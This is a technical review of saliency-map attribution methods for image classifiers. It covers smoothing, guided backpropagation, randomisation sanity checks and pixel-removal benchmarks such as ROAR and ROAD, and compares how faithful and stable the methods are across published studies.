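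The study did not repeat the sweep for IG, GBP or the other datasets, and used a radius of 0.2 for all of them. A different radius might have stabilised Grad on CIFAR-10 or changed the order of GBP and IG on ImageNet. The shape of the noise may also matter. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* compared uniform with Gaussian noise and found that uniform noise gave better robustness on some similarity metrics, but neither was best overall.

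Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much smoothed maps depend on choices such as the number of noisy copies averaged. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. With the noise fixed, they compared the map from 50 copies with those from 100, 200, 500 and 800. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. SSIM averaged 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but 0.96 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained versions. On ordinary networks, the pixel values still change after 50 copies, even though the maps may look settled.

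The number of copies also affected measures of accuracy. Two common tests add or remove pixels in order of importance and track the class probability. For the ordinary networks, when only the number of copies changed, the standard deviation of an image's score on these tests was about a fifth of the mean. In the supplement to *SAM*, maps made with noise of 0.1 or 0.3 also differed considerably from those made with 0.2. A single smoothed score, such as 0.59 for Grad-SG on ImageNet, therefore applies to one setting of SmoothGrad, and another setting might not give the same ranking.

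Noise can also push pixels outside the range the network has seen. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction gives a black pixel a negative value half the time. Most of an MNIST image is black, so nearly half the pixel values in its noisy copies are out of range. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that such samples add noise to the map, and propose choosing the input noise adaptively to reduce this effect. The 2024 preprint puts the proportion of this extra noise at about 12.6%.

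### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off between sensitivity and infidelity, but later work has mostly emphasised one. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that smoothing makes the explanations of a non-robust network strictly more robust, and that for SmoothGrad this can make them less faithful. They support this with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

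The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Tan and Tian show that a method can lose faithfulness as it gains robustness, while the 2019 paper shows that this does not always happen. Both cases occur in the radius sweep on MNIST. The later work does, however, contradict any general advice that smoothing never reduces faithfulness.

Some of the disagreement is about what a map should be faithful to. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different network, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of it. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) also treats SmoothGrad as explaining a smoothed surrogate, which makes the maps simpler but less faithful to the network people use. Ye and Farnia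 (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find that more smoothing increases stability and decreases fidelity. However, they define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient map, so smoothing is bound to lower it. Their result does not contradict the lower infidelity reported in 2019, since the plain gradient predicted the effect of large changes poorly.

The effect of smoothing also depends on the metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths maps by taking something close to the median, rather than the mean, over noisy copies. This slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on the usual metrics but raised it considerably on metrics designed to be robust to noise.

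Smoothing can hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged over more copies, the smoothed map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained version. Someone comparing the two maps might conclude that the networks work alike, although their plain gradients differ a great deal. GBP had a similar effect, raising the average similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. If SmoothGrad explains a smoothed network, we should expect its maps to become somewhat more similar to those of the adversarially trained network, because adversarial training also makes a network respond more smoothly. The map would then mislead readers about the original network, even though it accurately described the smoothed one.

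One way around this problem is to make the network smoother, so that its ordinary gradient needs no averaging. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Adversarial training alone made saliency maps sparser and more stable under changes to the input, but less stable by a measure that also accounts for the network's output. Adding feature-map smoothing restored stability and preserved faithfulness. This approach requires retraining, so it can't help explain a network already in use.

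## Whether guided backpropagation's low infidelity on ImageNet means it is faithful

Guided backpropagation had the lowest infidelity of the three methods on ImageNet in 2019, at 0.15 against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for the gradient, so by that measure it is the most faithful. However, its maps hardly changed when researchers put random weights into a network's later layers, which ruins the network's classifications, so the maps are poor candidates for explaining its decisions.

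The two findings are compatible. If the network relies on whatever stands out in a photograph, a map based on the photograph alone could predict fairly well how blanking squares changes the network's output.

### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in 2018. The tester computes a map for a trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, computes the map again and compares the two. The tester then randomises the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remain. In a companion test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. This network's weights contain no useful information about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

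They ran the weight test on an Inception v3 network for ImageNet, in 17 steps, and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They compared maps using rank correlation with and without the signs, SSIM, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the map. To check these measures, they compared Grad maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

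The gradient method passed the tests and guided backpropagation failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes guided backpropagation as independent of the network's weights and training data, despite its superior results on other metrics. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it essentially an edge detector, a routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The textbook also treats passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

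Part of the original evidence against GBP was wrong, however. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept GBP's maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. When they randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, GBP's maps for 200 images still stayed the same. The corrected finding is that GBP's maps don't depend on the later layers, though they do depend on some of the network's weights. That is still a serious failing, because the last layer turns the network's features into class scores.

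### Why GBP partly redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows where this comes from, starting with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Each filter has a weight vector w, covers a small patch y of the image, and is on if w·y is positive. In the backward pass, every filter that is on adds its weights to the map, multiplied by the signal from the layer above.

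The filters that are on all have weights pointing somewhat towards the patch, because otherwise they would be off. If the signals from above are positive, the parts of the weights that point along the patch add up, while the parts that point in other directions cancel. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation c, the average contribution per filter, counting filters that are off as zero, is

E[w if w·y > 0, otherwise 0] = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

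which is a positive multiple of the patch. GBP lets only positive signals through, so it redraws each patch, and the patches together make up the picture. The class doesn't matter. Grad lets both signs through, and with random weights they are equally common, so the patch cancels out and leaves noise.

Eight hidden units are enough to show the effect. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.92, 0.38), and the units have weight vectors of length 1 pointing every 45 degrees, starting at (1, 0). This image turns on four of the units. Class A gives those four the output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, counterclockwise from (0.71, −0.71), and class B gives them the opposite weights.

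| | Grad | GBP |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0.41, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Class B | (−0.41, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two Grad maps are exact opposites, as they should be, because whatever raises one score lowers the other. The GBP maps have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each other and 0.92 with the image. With many more units and random output weights, both GBP maps would come close to the image.

Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are needed to reconstruct a patch with an error below 0.1. Good reconstruction depends on the patches being small. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reconstructed a shrunken photograph less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters did.

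GBP recovers only part of the image in a trained network, because trained weights are not random. First-layer filters in a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This leaves mostly the outline and texture of the object. In VGG-16, the backward signals from different units in the first fully connected layer produce almost the same picture. GBP adds these pictures with positive weights only, so the sum hardly changes even if a different class changes those weights.

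Nie and colleagues' experiments support this. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, Grad's maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than GBP's. When a tiny perturbation made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat, Grad's map changed a great deal while GBP's stayed almost the same. In a third experiment, they loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random. The GBP map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, but randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry.

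Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods with modified backward rules also ignore later layers, though for a different mathematical reason. Some of these rules multiply the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) three times turns the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (14, 13) and (13, 14), which have a cosine of 0.997. After enough layers, every starting signal ends up pointing the same way, so the last layer can only change the size or sign of the map. This theorem doesn't apply to GBP, which keeps negative weights and removes only negative signals, so for GBP they refer to the image-recovery theory.

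Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, cover both kinds of method with one argument. They prove that in a network with a single hidden layer, filtering out negative contributions aligns the map more closely with the image for any random weights that favour no direction, whether or not they are Gaussian. They also prove that in deeper networks, alignment at one layer improves alignment at the next. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between map and image rose as they applied GBP's rule to more layers. It was considerably higher with random weights than with trained ones, so training makes a GBP map less like the image.

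### Infidelity and randomisation in the same study

Yeh and colleagues ran their own randomisation test on a ResNet-50, replacing the final layer's weights with random ones. They report the average rank correlation between the maps before and after.

| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grad-SG | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| IG | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| IG-SG | 0.16 | 0.62 |
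| Optimal map for blanked squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that every method passes if the maps keep their signs. They also take the optimal map's low correlation as support for the idea that maps with low infidelity are faithful to the network. They left out GBP, the obvious counterexample. Its infidelity on ImageNet was well below Grad's, so by this reasoning its maps should have changed more than Grad's, but the other studies suggest that they would have changed much less.

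The high correlations for absolute values may come partly from the photographs. Yeh and colleagues note that gradient-based maps for the randomised network tend to highlight bright objects, which is expected when gradients are multiplied by the image. For example, if brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and multiplied by two independent sets of Gaussian gradients, the absolute values of the two resulting maps have a Pearson correlation of about 0.30.

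*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect of multiplication. It also tracked infidelity and max-sensitivity as an Inception network was randomised from the top down. It concentrated on IG and averaged these scores over ten images.

| Layers randomised | Infidelity, multiplied | Infidelity, raw | Max-sensitivity, multiplied | Max-sensitivity, raw |
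|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Final layer | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Down to the last convolutional group | 1,234 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Down to the group before it | 12.7 million | 17,916 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| All | 1.36 million | 3,497 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Max-sensitivity barely changes when randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned. Infidelity first falls by a factor of 44 and then rises by many orders of magnitude. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think it rises because random weights make the network's function less smooth. The size of the network's outputs probably matters too, since infidelity grows with their square.

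They scored each map against the randomised network that produced it. A low score in the second row is therefore not a mistake, because a map can be faithful to a useless network. Scoring the maps this way also means the experiment can't show whether a map from the wrong network would score well on the right one, which is what we would need to know about guided backpropagation.

The same IG map can pass or fail the randomisation test depending on the similarity measure. By SSIM, IG maps multiplied by the input stayed about twice as similar to the originals as raw IG maps did, because the input image was still in them. By rank correlation, the similarity of both kinds of map to the originals fell close to zero as soon as the final layer was randomised. Raw GBP maps aren't multiplied by the input, so multiplication can't be the reason they fail.

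### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the usual datasets bias the test against GBP. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps are then similar because of the task, rather than a fault in GBP. In their causal account, the task affects both the trained network and the test images, so a fair test has to compare maps over a range of tasks.

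Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the features that determine the label differ from the most visible ones. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify only the object from a chosen group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Both Grad and GBP highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both photographs. They conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer Grad to GBP.

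This evidence consists mainly of example pictures, but it refutes the claim that GBP is only an edge detector, since an edge detector would have outlined the baboon too. The evidence is still compatible with partial image recovery, because a network for which the baboon is irrelevant can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers, and GBP's maps depend on those layers. A harder test would use a network that recognises both objects and generate a separate map for each.

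Binder and colleagues raise another objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They found that randomisation tests and tests that blank out pixels rank methods inconsistently. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the argument, randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so units with large activations keep contributing strongly. A map may then stay similar because much of the network's computation has survived, which would make the similarity weaker evidence of a bad method.

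Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of large activations. They started GBP from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero, and in the upper layers the maps were the same. When they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, GBP's maps lost much of their content. So GBP does react to some changes in the upper layers, but its maps stay aligned with the image when the weights are random. That explains why GBP fails to respond to randomised weights, but it is still a failure, because a network with random upper layers can't classify anything.

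In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström and colleagues try to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over noisy samples first, since a noisy map can seem sensitive to new weights only because of its noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the original test to a new type of image classifier, and found more similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

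These objections don't show that GBP explains why a network chose one class over another. The criticism that it doesn't is based on comparisons between classes, which involve no random weights.

### Three reasons why GBP could score well anyway

If guided backpropagation's map is a filtered copy of the photograph, the most likely explanation for its low infidelity is a combination of the shape of the perturbations, multiplication by the image, and optimal scaling.

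The ImageNet squares are large, so a map's total over each square matters much more than its fine detail. Removing a square that covers part of the object should usually lower the model's score more than removing one that covers sky or grass. GBP's maps concentrate on the object's edges and texture, whereas Grad's values fluctuate in sign from pixel to pixel, so their total over a square may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for GBP's success on such tests. They argue that high values mark pixels that feed many active units, and that removing those pixels disrupts the decision.

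An edge map on its own would not predict much, because its values are positive on the bright side of an edge and negative on the dark side, so they cancel when summed. Multiplying by the image prevents this. For example, a simple filter turns neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.2 and 0.8 into −0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 0. After multiplication, they are −0.06 and 0.24, which sum to 0.18. If the filter subtracts the average brightness of a square, the sum after multiplication is the variance of the brightness times the number of pixels, which is never negative. A filtered copy of the photograph, multiplied by the photograph, therefore measures local contrast, which is a reasonable guide to where the object is.

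Optimal scaling then converts contrast into points of class score, so the map only has to get the proportions right, and even very crude proportions might be enough. Suppose that all squares have the same size and that Grad's 0.25 is the score of a map with no predictive value. If blanking a square lowers the class score by 0.32 on average, a uniform map would score 0.25 − 0.32², or about 0.15, the same as GBP. An average drop of 0.32 would not be surprising, because the root-mean-square drop would be 0.5.

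GBP's score may still be meaningful despite this calculation. IG's multiplied map also has a positive total whenever the photograph scores higher than a black image, yet IG did hardly better than Grad. A positive total is therefore not enough to explain GBP's low infidelity, and its values must also be distributed more usefully over the photograph. Some of that advantage may come from training, since the convolutional layers remove background that the network doesn't use. Zheng and colleagues fed GBP's maps back into a ResNet-18 as images. When the network's decision stayed much the same, its original classification was more likely to be correct, which suggests that the maps retain information the network uses.

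GBP would do much worse if the photograph contained two competing objects. Suppose that blanking a cat lowers the cat score by 1, blanking a dog next to it raises that score by 1, and GBP gives both animals the same total. GBP's predictions are then uncorrelated with the actual changes in score, and scaling its map can't make it better than a blank one. Sixt and colleagues point out that images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the datasets used for the 2019 scores, contain a single class of object, which hides this weakness.

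### The control that is missing

An experiment could settle whether GBP's infidelity of 0.15 reflects the network or the photograph, but none of these studies reports one. It would use the same network, photographs and squares as the 2019 test, and would score three more maps: a uniform map, the output of an ordinary edge detector, and the GBP map of a network with random weights. It would multiply each map by the image and scale it optimally before scoring it. It would have to score the random network's map against the trained network's losses, not the random network's.

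If the edge detector also scored about 0.15, GBP's lead over Grad would be evidence about photographs rather than about GBP. If it scored close to 0.25, the learned weights would have to account for most of the lead. Randomising the fully connected layers first and then the convolutional layers as well would narrow this down further. The theory predicts that a GBP map's infidelity should stay low after the first stage, and that the second should remove any advantage that came from training.

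The experiment would require little compute. The actual losses depend on the network and the squares but not on the map, so the same 50,000 blanked images, 1,000 for each of 50 photographs, could be used for every map in the comparison.

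## How the ranking changes with the faithfulness metric

*How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?*, the January 2019 first draft of the paper by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, measured faithfulness with a correlation. Infidelity replaced it in a later draft. IG has the lowest infidelity of the three methods on MNIST, but it came last on the correlation measure.

### Correlations in the first draft

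For each of 100 images per dataset, Yeh and colleagues picked 500 random sets of pixels, each containing 300 pixels on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. They changed every pixel in a set by a random amount, up to half the range from black to white. They calculated each map's predicted change in score the same way as for the infidelity of a raw map. The faithfulness score is the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the map predicts nothing. This is a variant of Sensitivity-n, which blanks the pixels instead. They avoided blanking because it favours maps with high values at bright pixels.

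| Map | MNIST | MNIST, smoothed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad, raw | 0.632 | 0.830 | 0.056 | 0.213 |
| GBP, raw | 0.619 | 0.826 | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| IG, multiplied | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.084 | 0.163 |
| Grad, multiplied | 0.448 | 0.523 | 0.073 | 0.232 |

The CIFAR-10 scores without smoothing are too low to rank. A squared correlation is roughly the share of the variation that a map accounts for. This share is 40% for raw Grad on MNIST but below 1% for every unsmoothed map on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the three-way tie in the later infidelity scores. Grad and GBP again have almost the same scores on both datasets, so the guided rule may not have taken effect on these networks in the draft either.

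On MNIST, IG scores low mostly because of the format of its map. The draft used raw maps for Grad and GBP but a map multiplied by the image for IG, and the draft's formula suits only raw maps. Multiplying Grad's map by the image lowers its correlation from 0.632 to 0.448, slightly below IG's 0.465.

A linear network shows how large this penalty can be. Suppose every pixel has the same weight, and a fifth of the image is white and the rest black. The multiplied map gives each pixel's exact contribution to the score, but it is zero on the black background, so it predicts no effect when background pixels get brighter. If the random changes average zero and have the same spread at every pixel, the correlation between predicted and actual score changes is √0.2, or about 0.45, for the multiplied map and 1 for the raw map. Yeh and colleagues kept pixels between black and white, so black pixels could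 only brighten, which would raise the 0.45 somewhat but still leave it below 1.

The draft has no raw version of IG, so the only fair comparison is between the multiplied maps, where IG leads Grad by 0.017 without smoothing and trails it by 0.035 with smoothing. In the published paper, IG's infidelity for multiplied maps on MNIST is 21% below Grad's. When the formats match, the change of metric therefore removes most of IG's lead but doesn't reverse the order of IG and Grad. This is plausible because the infidelity test blanks out squares of the image, and IG averages gradients along the path to a black image.

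Smoothing raised every correlation in the table. It also lowered max-sensitivity in nearly every case, but for IG on CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity rose from 1.325 to 1.349 and average sensitivity from 1.174 to 1.240. Yeh and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps IG less because IG is already an average. In the published paper, smoothing does lower IG's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10, from 1.08 to 0.90. The draft used stronger noise, up to 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.2, which may explain the difference.

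Infidelity is much lower on adversarially trained networks, but that could be just because their class scores vary less. The correlations show that the maps also predict these networks better. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes, and adversarial training raises Grad's from 0.632 to 0.802 on MNIST and from 0.056 to 0.358 on CIFAR-10.

### Three metrics applied to the same maps

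The draft and the published paper changed pixels in different ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. We can isolate it with the example network, 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The tester again starts at (1, 1) and blanks pixel 1, pixel 2 and then both. Blanking pixel 1 or both pixels lowers the score by 1, while blanking only pixel 2 raises it by 1.

| Metric | Better | Grad | IG | GBP |
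|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, unscaled | Lower | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Infidelity, scaled | Lower | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | Higher | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Score left after each deletion | Lower | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

GBP has the worst unscaled infidelity but a perfect correlation, because its predictions of 2, 0 and 2 are all too high by 1 and correlation ignores a constant error. That error matters for predicting how much the score will fall, but not for finding which changes will lower it most.

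The last row is a deletion test. The tester removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the network's output after each step. A good map makes the output fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels. All three maps rank pixel 1 above pixel 2, so both tests score them equally, even though GBP's map is wrong about pixel 2.

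*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) traces tests that alter an image and measure the fall in the network's output back to Samek and colleagues. It notes that the output may fall only because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network, a weakness that infidelity shares.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this weakness is. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

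Their test, remove and retrain or ROAR, therefore works as follows.

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy means a better map, because the map found the pixels that carried the information.

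"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). It compared the methods with a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. It also ran the opposite test, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy is better.

The table gives the accuracy when a tenth of the pixels remain. The first number in each cell is for keeping the top-ranked tenth. The second is for removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom tenth.

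| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 / 63.53 | 68.13 / 68.37 | 37.24 / 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 / 65.94 | 69.08 / 69.58 | 44.81 / 44.33 |
| Grad | 67.63 / 66.75 | 78.82 / 78.36 | 57.51 / 56.08 |
| IG | 70.38 / 68.20 | 82.35 / 80.87 | 62.64 / 60.30 |
| GBP | 71.03 / 70.38 | 77.31 / 75.69 | 62.59 / 59.76 |

Under ROAR, all three methods do worse here than both a random ranking and the edge detector. Hooker and colleagues report that this holds at every percentage of pixels removed, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation beats the random ranking on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, when only the top 10% of pixels are removed.

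The two tests also rank the three methods in opposite orders on every dataset. On ImageNet, keeping the top tenth ranks GBP first, then IG, then Grad, which matches the infidelity ranking from 2019. ROAR at 90% ranks Grad first, then IG, then GBP.

The likely reason is the sign of the map values. For each method, networks trained on only the top or only the bottom tenth of the ranking reach nearly the same accuracy, far above that of a network trained on a random tenth. The bottom tenth of a signed map contains the most negative values, which also mark pixels that strongly affect the score, while the unimportant pixels are in the middle. ROAR at 90% removes the top and middle but leaves the negative pixels, from which a new network learns very well. When Hooker and colleagues squared the map values before ranking, which moves large negative values to the top, all three methods did slightly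 better than random, and GBP's accuracy at 90% improved by about 8 points. So ROAR is good evidence against ranking pixels by signed values but weaker evidence that these methods can't find important pixels at all, although doing only slightly better than random after squaring is still a poor result.

IG also entered this test as a multiplied map and the other two as raw maps, the same mismatch as in the 2019 draft.

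Under ROAR, SmoothGrad made Grad and IG worse, contrary to both the draft's correlations and the published infidelity scores. On Birdsnap, with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy rose from 56.08% to 65.02% for Grad and from 60.30% to 64.54% for IG. GBP improved, with accuracy falling from 59.76% to 47.71%. The sign problem seems to be involved too, because smoothing also raised Grad's accuracy from 57.51% to 64.64% when the top tenth of pixels was kept, which that test counts as an improvement. Squaring each noisy map before averaging had a large effect. A network trained on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed by this variant of Grad reached only 11.09% accuracy.

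Other studies of ROAR on CIFAR-10 also found weak results for these methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy with IG and GBP did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that IG did badly even though it satisfies completeness.

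### Does retraining test the network or the data?

Retraining is a problem because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. They expect to detect this redundancy by removing more pixels until no copy of the information remains, when accuracy should drop sharply.

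They supported this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

The reply works when the original network uses all the available information, but fails when the network relies on one of two redundant clues. In the 2019 study with human participants, a classifier trained on pictures with matching captions learned to use the picture and ignore the caption. A correct map for it highlights the picture. If a tester removed the picture and retrained, the new network could learn to read the caption. Accuracy would then stay high, and the correct map would get a bad score. Removing the caption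 as well would eventually cause a sharp drop in accuracy, but the drop would not show which clue the original network had used. ROAR is therefore a reasonable test of whether a map finds informative pixels, but a doubtful test of whether it explains a particular network, which is the purpose of a saliency map.

### Information in the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a different fault in ROAR. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, which is then painted over, and the retrained network learns the answer from the position of the painted patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

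They express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write J for the altered image, C for its class and M for the mask, the pattern of removed pixels. Then

info(J; C) = info(J; C | M) + info(M; C) − info(M; C | J)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask alone carries about the class. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the altered image, and a fixed fill colour makes that easy.

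The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only black-and-white masks. With masks from IG-SG, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 84.5% for their network for the full images.

The ROAD test, short for remove and debias, makes it hard to see where pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each neighbour that shares a side has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. Because the filled images look more natural, the original network can handle them, and retraining becomes largely unnecessary. Evaluating a method this way takes about 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

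One check on the new filling compared how eight methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first with how they ranked when the least important were removed first. With a fixed fill colour, the rank correlation between the two was about zero. The new filling raised it to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

Rong and colleagues did not test Grad, but their results for the smoothed versions of IG and GBP show how much the procedure matters. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30% of the pixels are removed.

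| Test | Better | IG-SG | GBP-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, fixed colour | Lower | 22.0 | 58.7 |
| ROAR | Lower | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| ROAD, most important first | Lower | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| ROAD, least important first | Higher | 81.8 | 63.8 |

IG-SG leads by 37 points in an ordinary deletion test, trails slightly in ROAR, and leads again in ROAD. In ROAD, removing the pixels GBP-SG ranks least important lowers the network's accuracy more than removing those it ranks most important. The signs of the attributions could again be the cause, since the two sides of an edge often fall at opposite ends of GBP's ranking.

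ROAD and ROAR also produce different rankings for smoothed versions of IG. Under ROAD, IG-SG ranked first, plain IG second and the squared version third. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR experiments, the squared version was far ahead of the other two, though those experiments used larger photographs.

ROAD has not ended the disagreement. On Food-101, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's, the new filling made the two removal orders slightly less consistent without retraining, which is how ROAD is run. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were very close there, so small differences could change the ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that blurring a map, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, improves its ROAD score in most comparisons. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it, and ROAD scores must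 therefore still depend on the shape of the removed area.

### How reliable the metrics are

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) borrows three checks from psychological testing, where researchers also measure things that nobody can observe directly.

- *Inter-rater reliability* treats each image as a judge that ranks the saliency methods. If the metric is reliable, the judges should broadly agree.
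- *Inter-method reliability* asks whether an image that gets a high score with one method also gets a high score with the others.
- *Internal consistency* asks whether different metrics for the same property agree about the same method.

The metrics showed little agreement with one another. Shanklin and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the checks behind this result, adds that a metric must be reliable to be valid. Reliability is not sufficient, because a metric can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

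Nobody can check inter-rater reliability from the published 2019 scores, because they are only averages over images.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) compares 14 metrics on a larger scale, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Its nine methods include IG, GBP and SmoothGrad. It adds three dummy maps that contain no information about the network: random values, a Sobel filter and a bright blob in the centre of the picture.

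Max-sensitivity performed well. It ranked methods almost exactly as average sensitivity did and gave the blob, which never changes, the best score, as its definition requires. The faithfulness metrics did much worse. No two showed statistically significant agreement across all the networks and datasets, and none consistently ranked the dummy maps last. With a ResNet-50, random maps even ranked well on the deletion test. Infidelity was not tested, so these results are not direct evidence against it, but several of the tested metrics, like infidelity, blank pixels and compare the change in output with the map.

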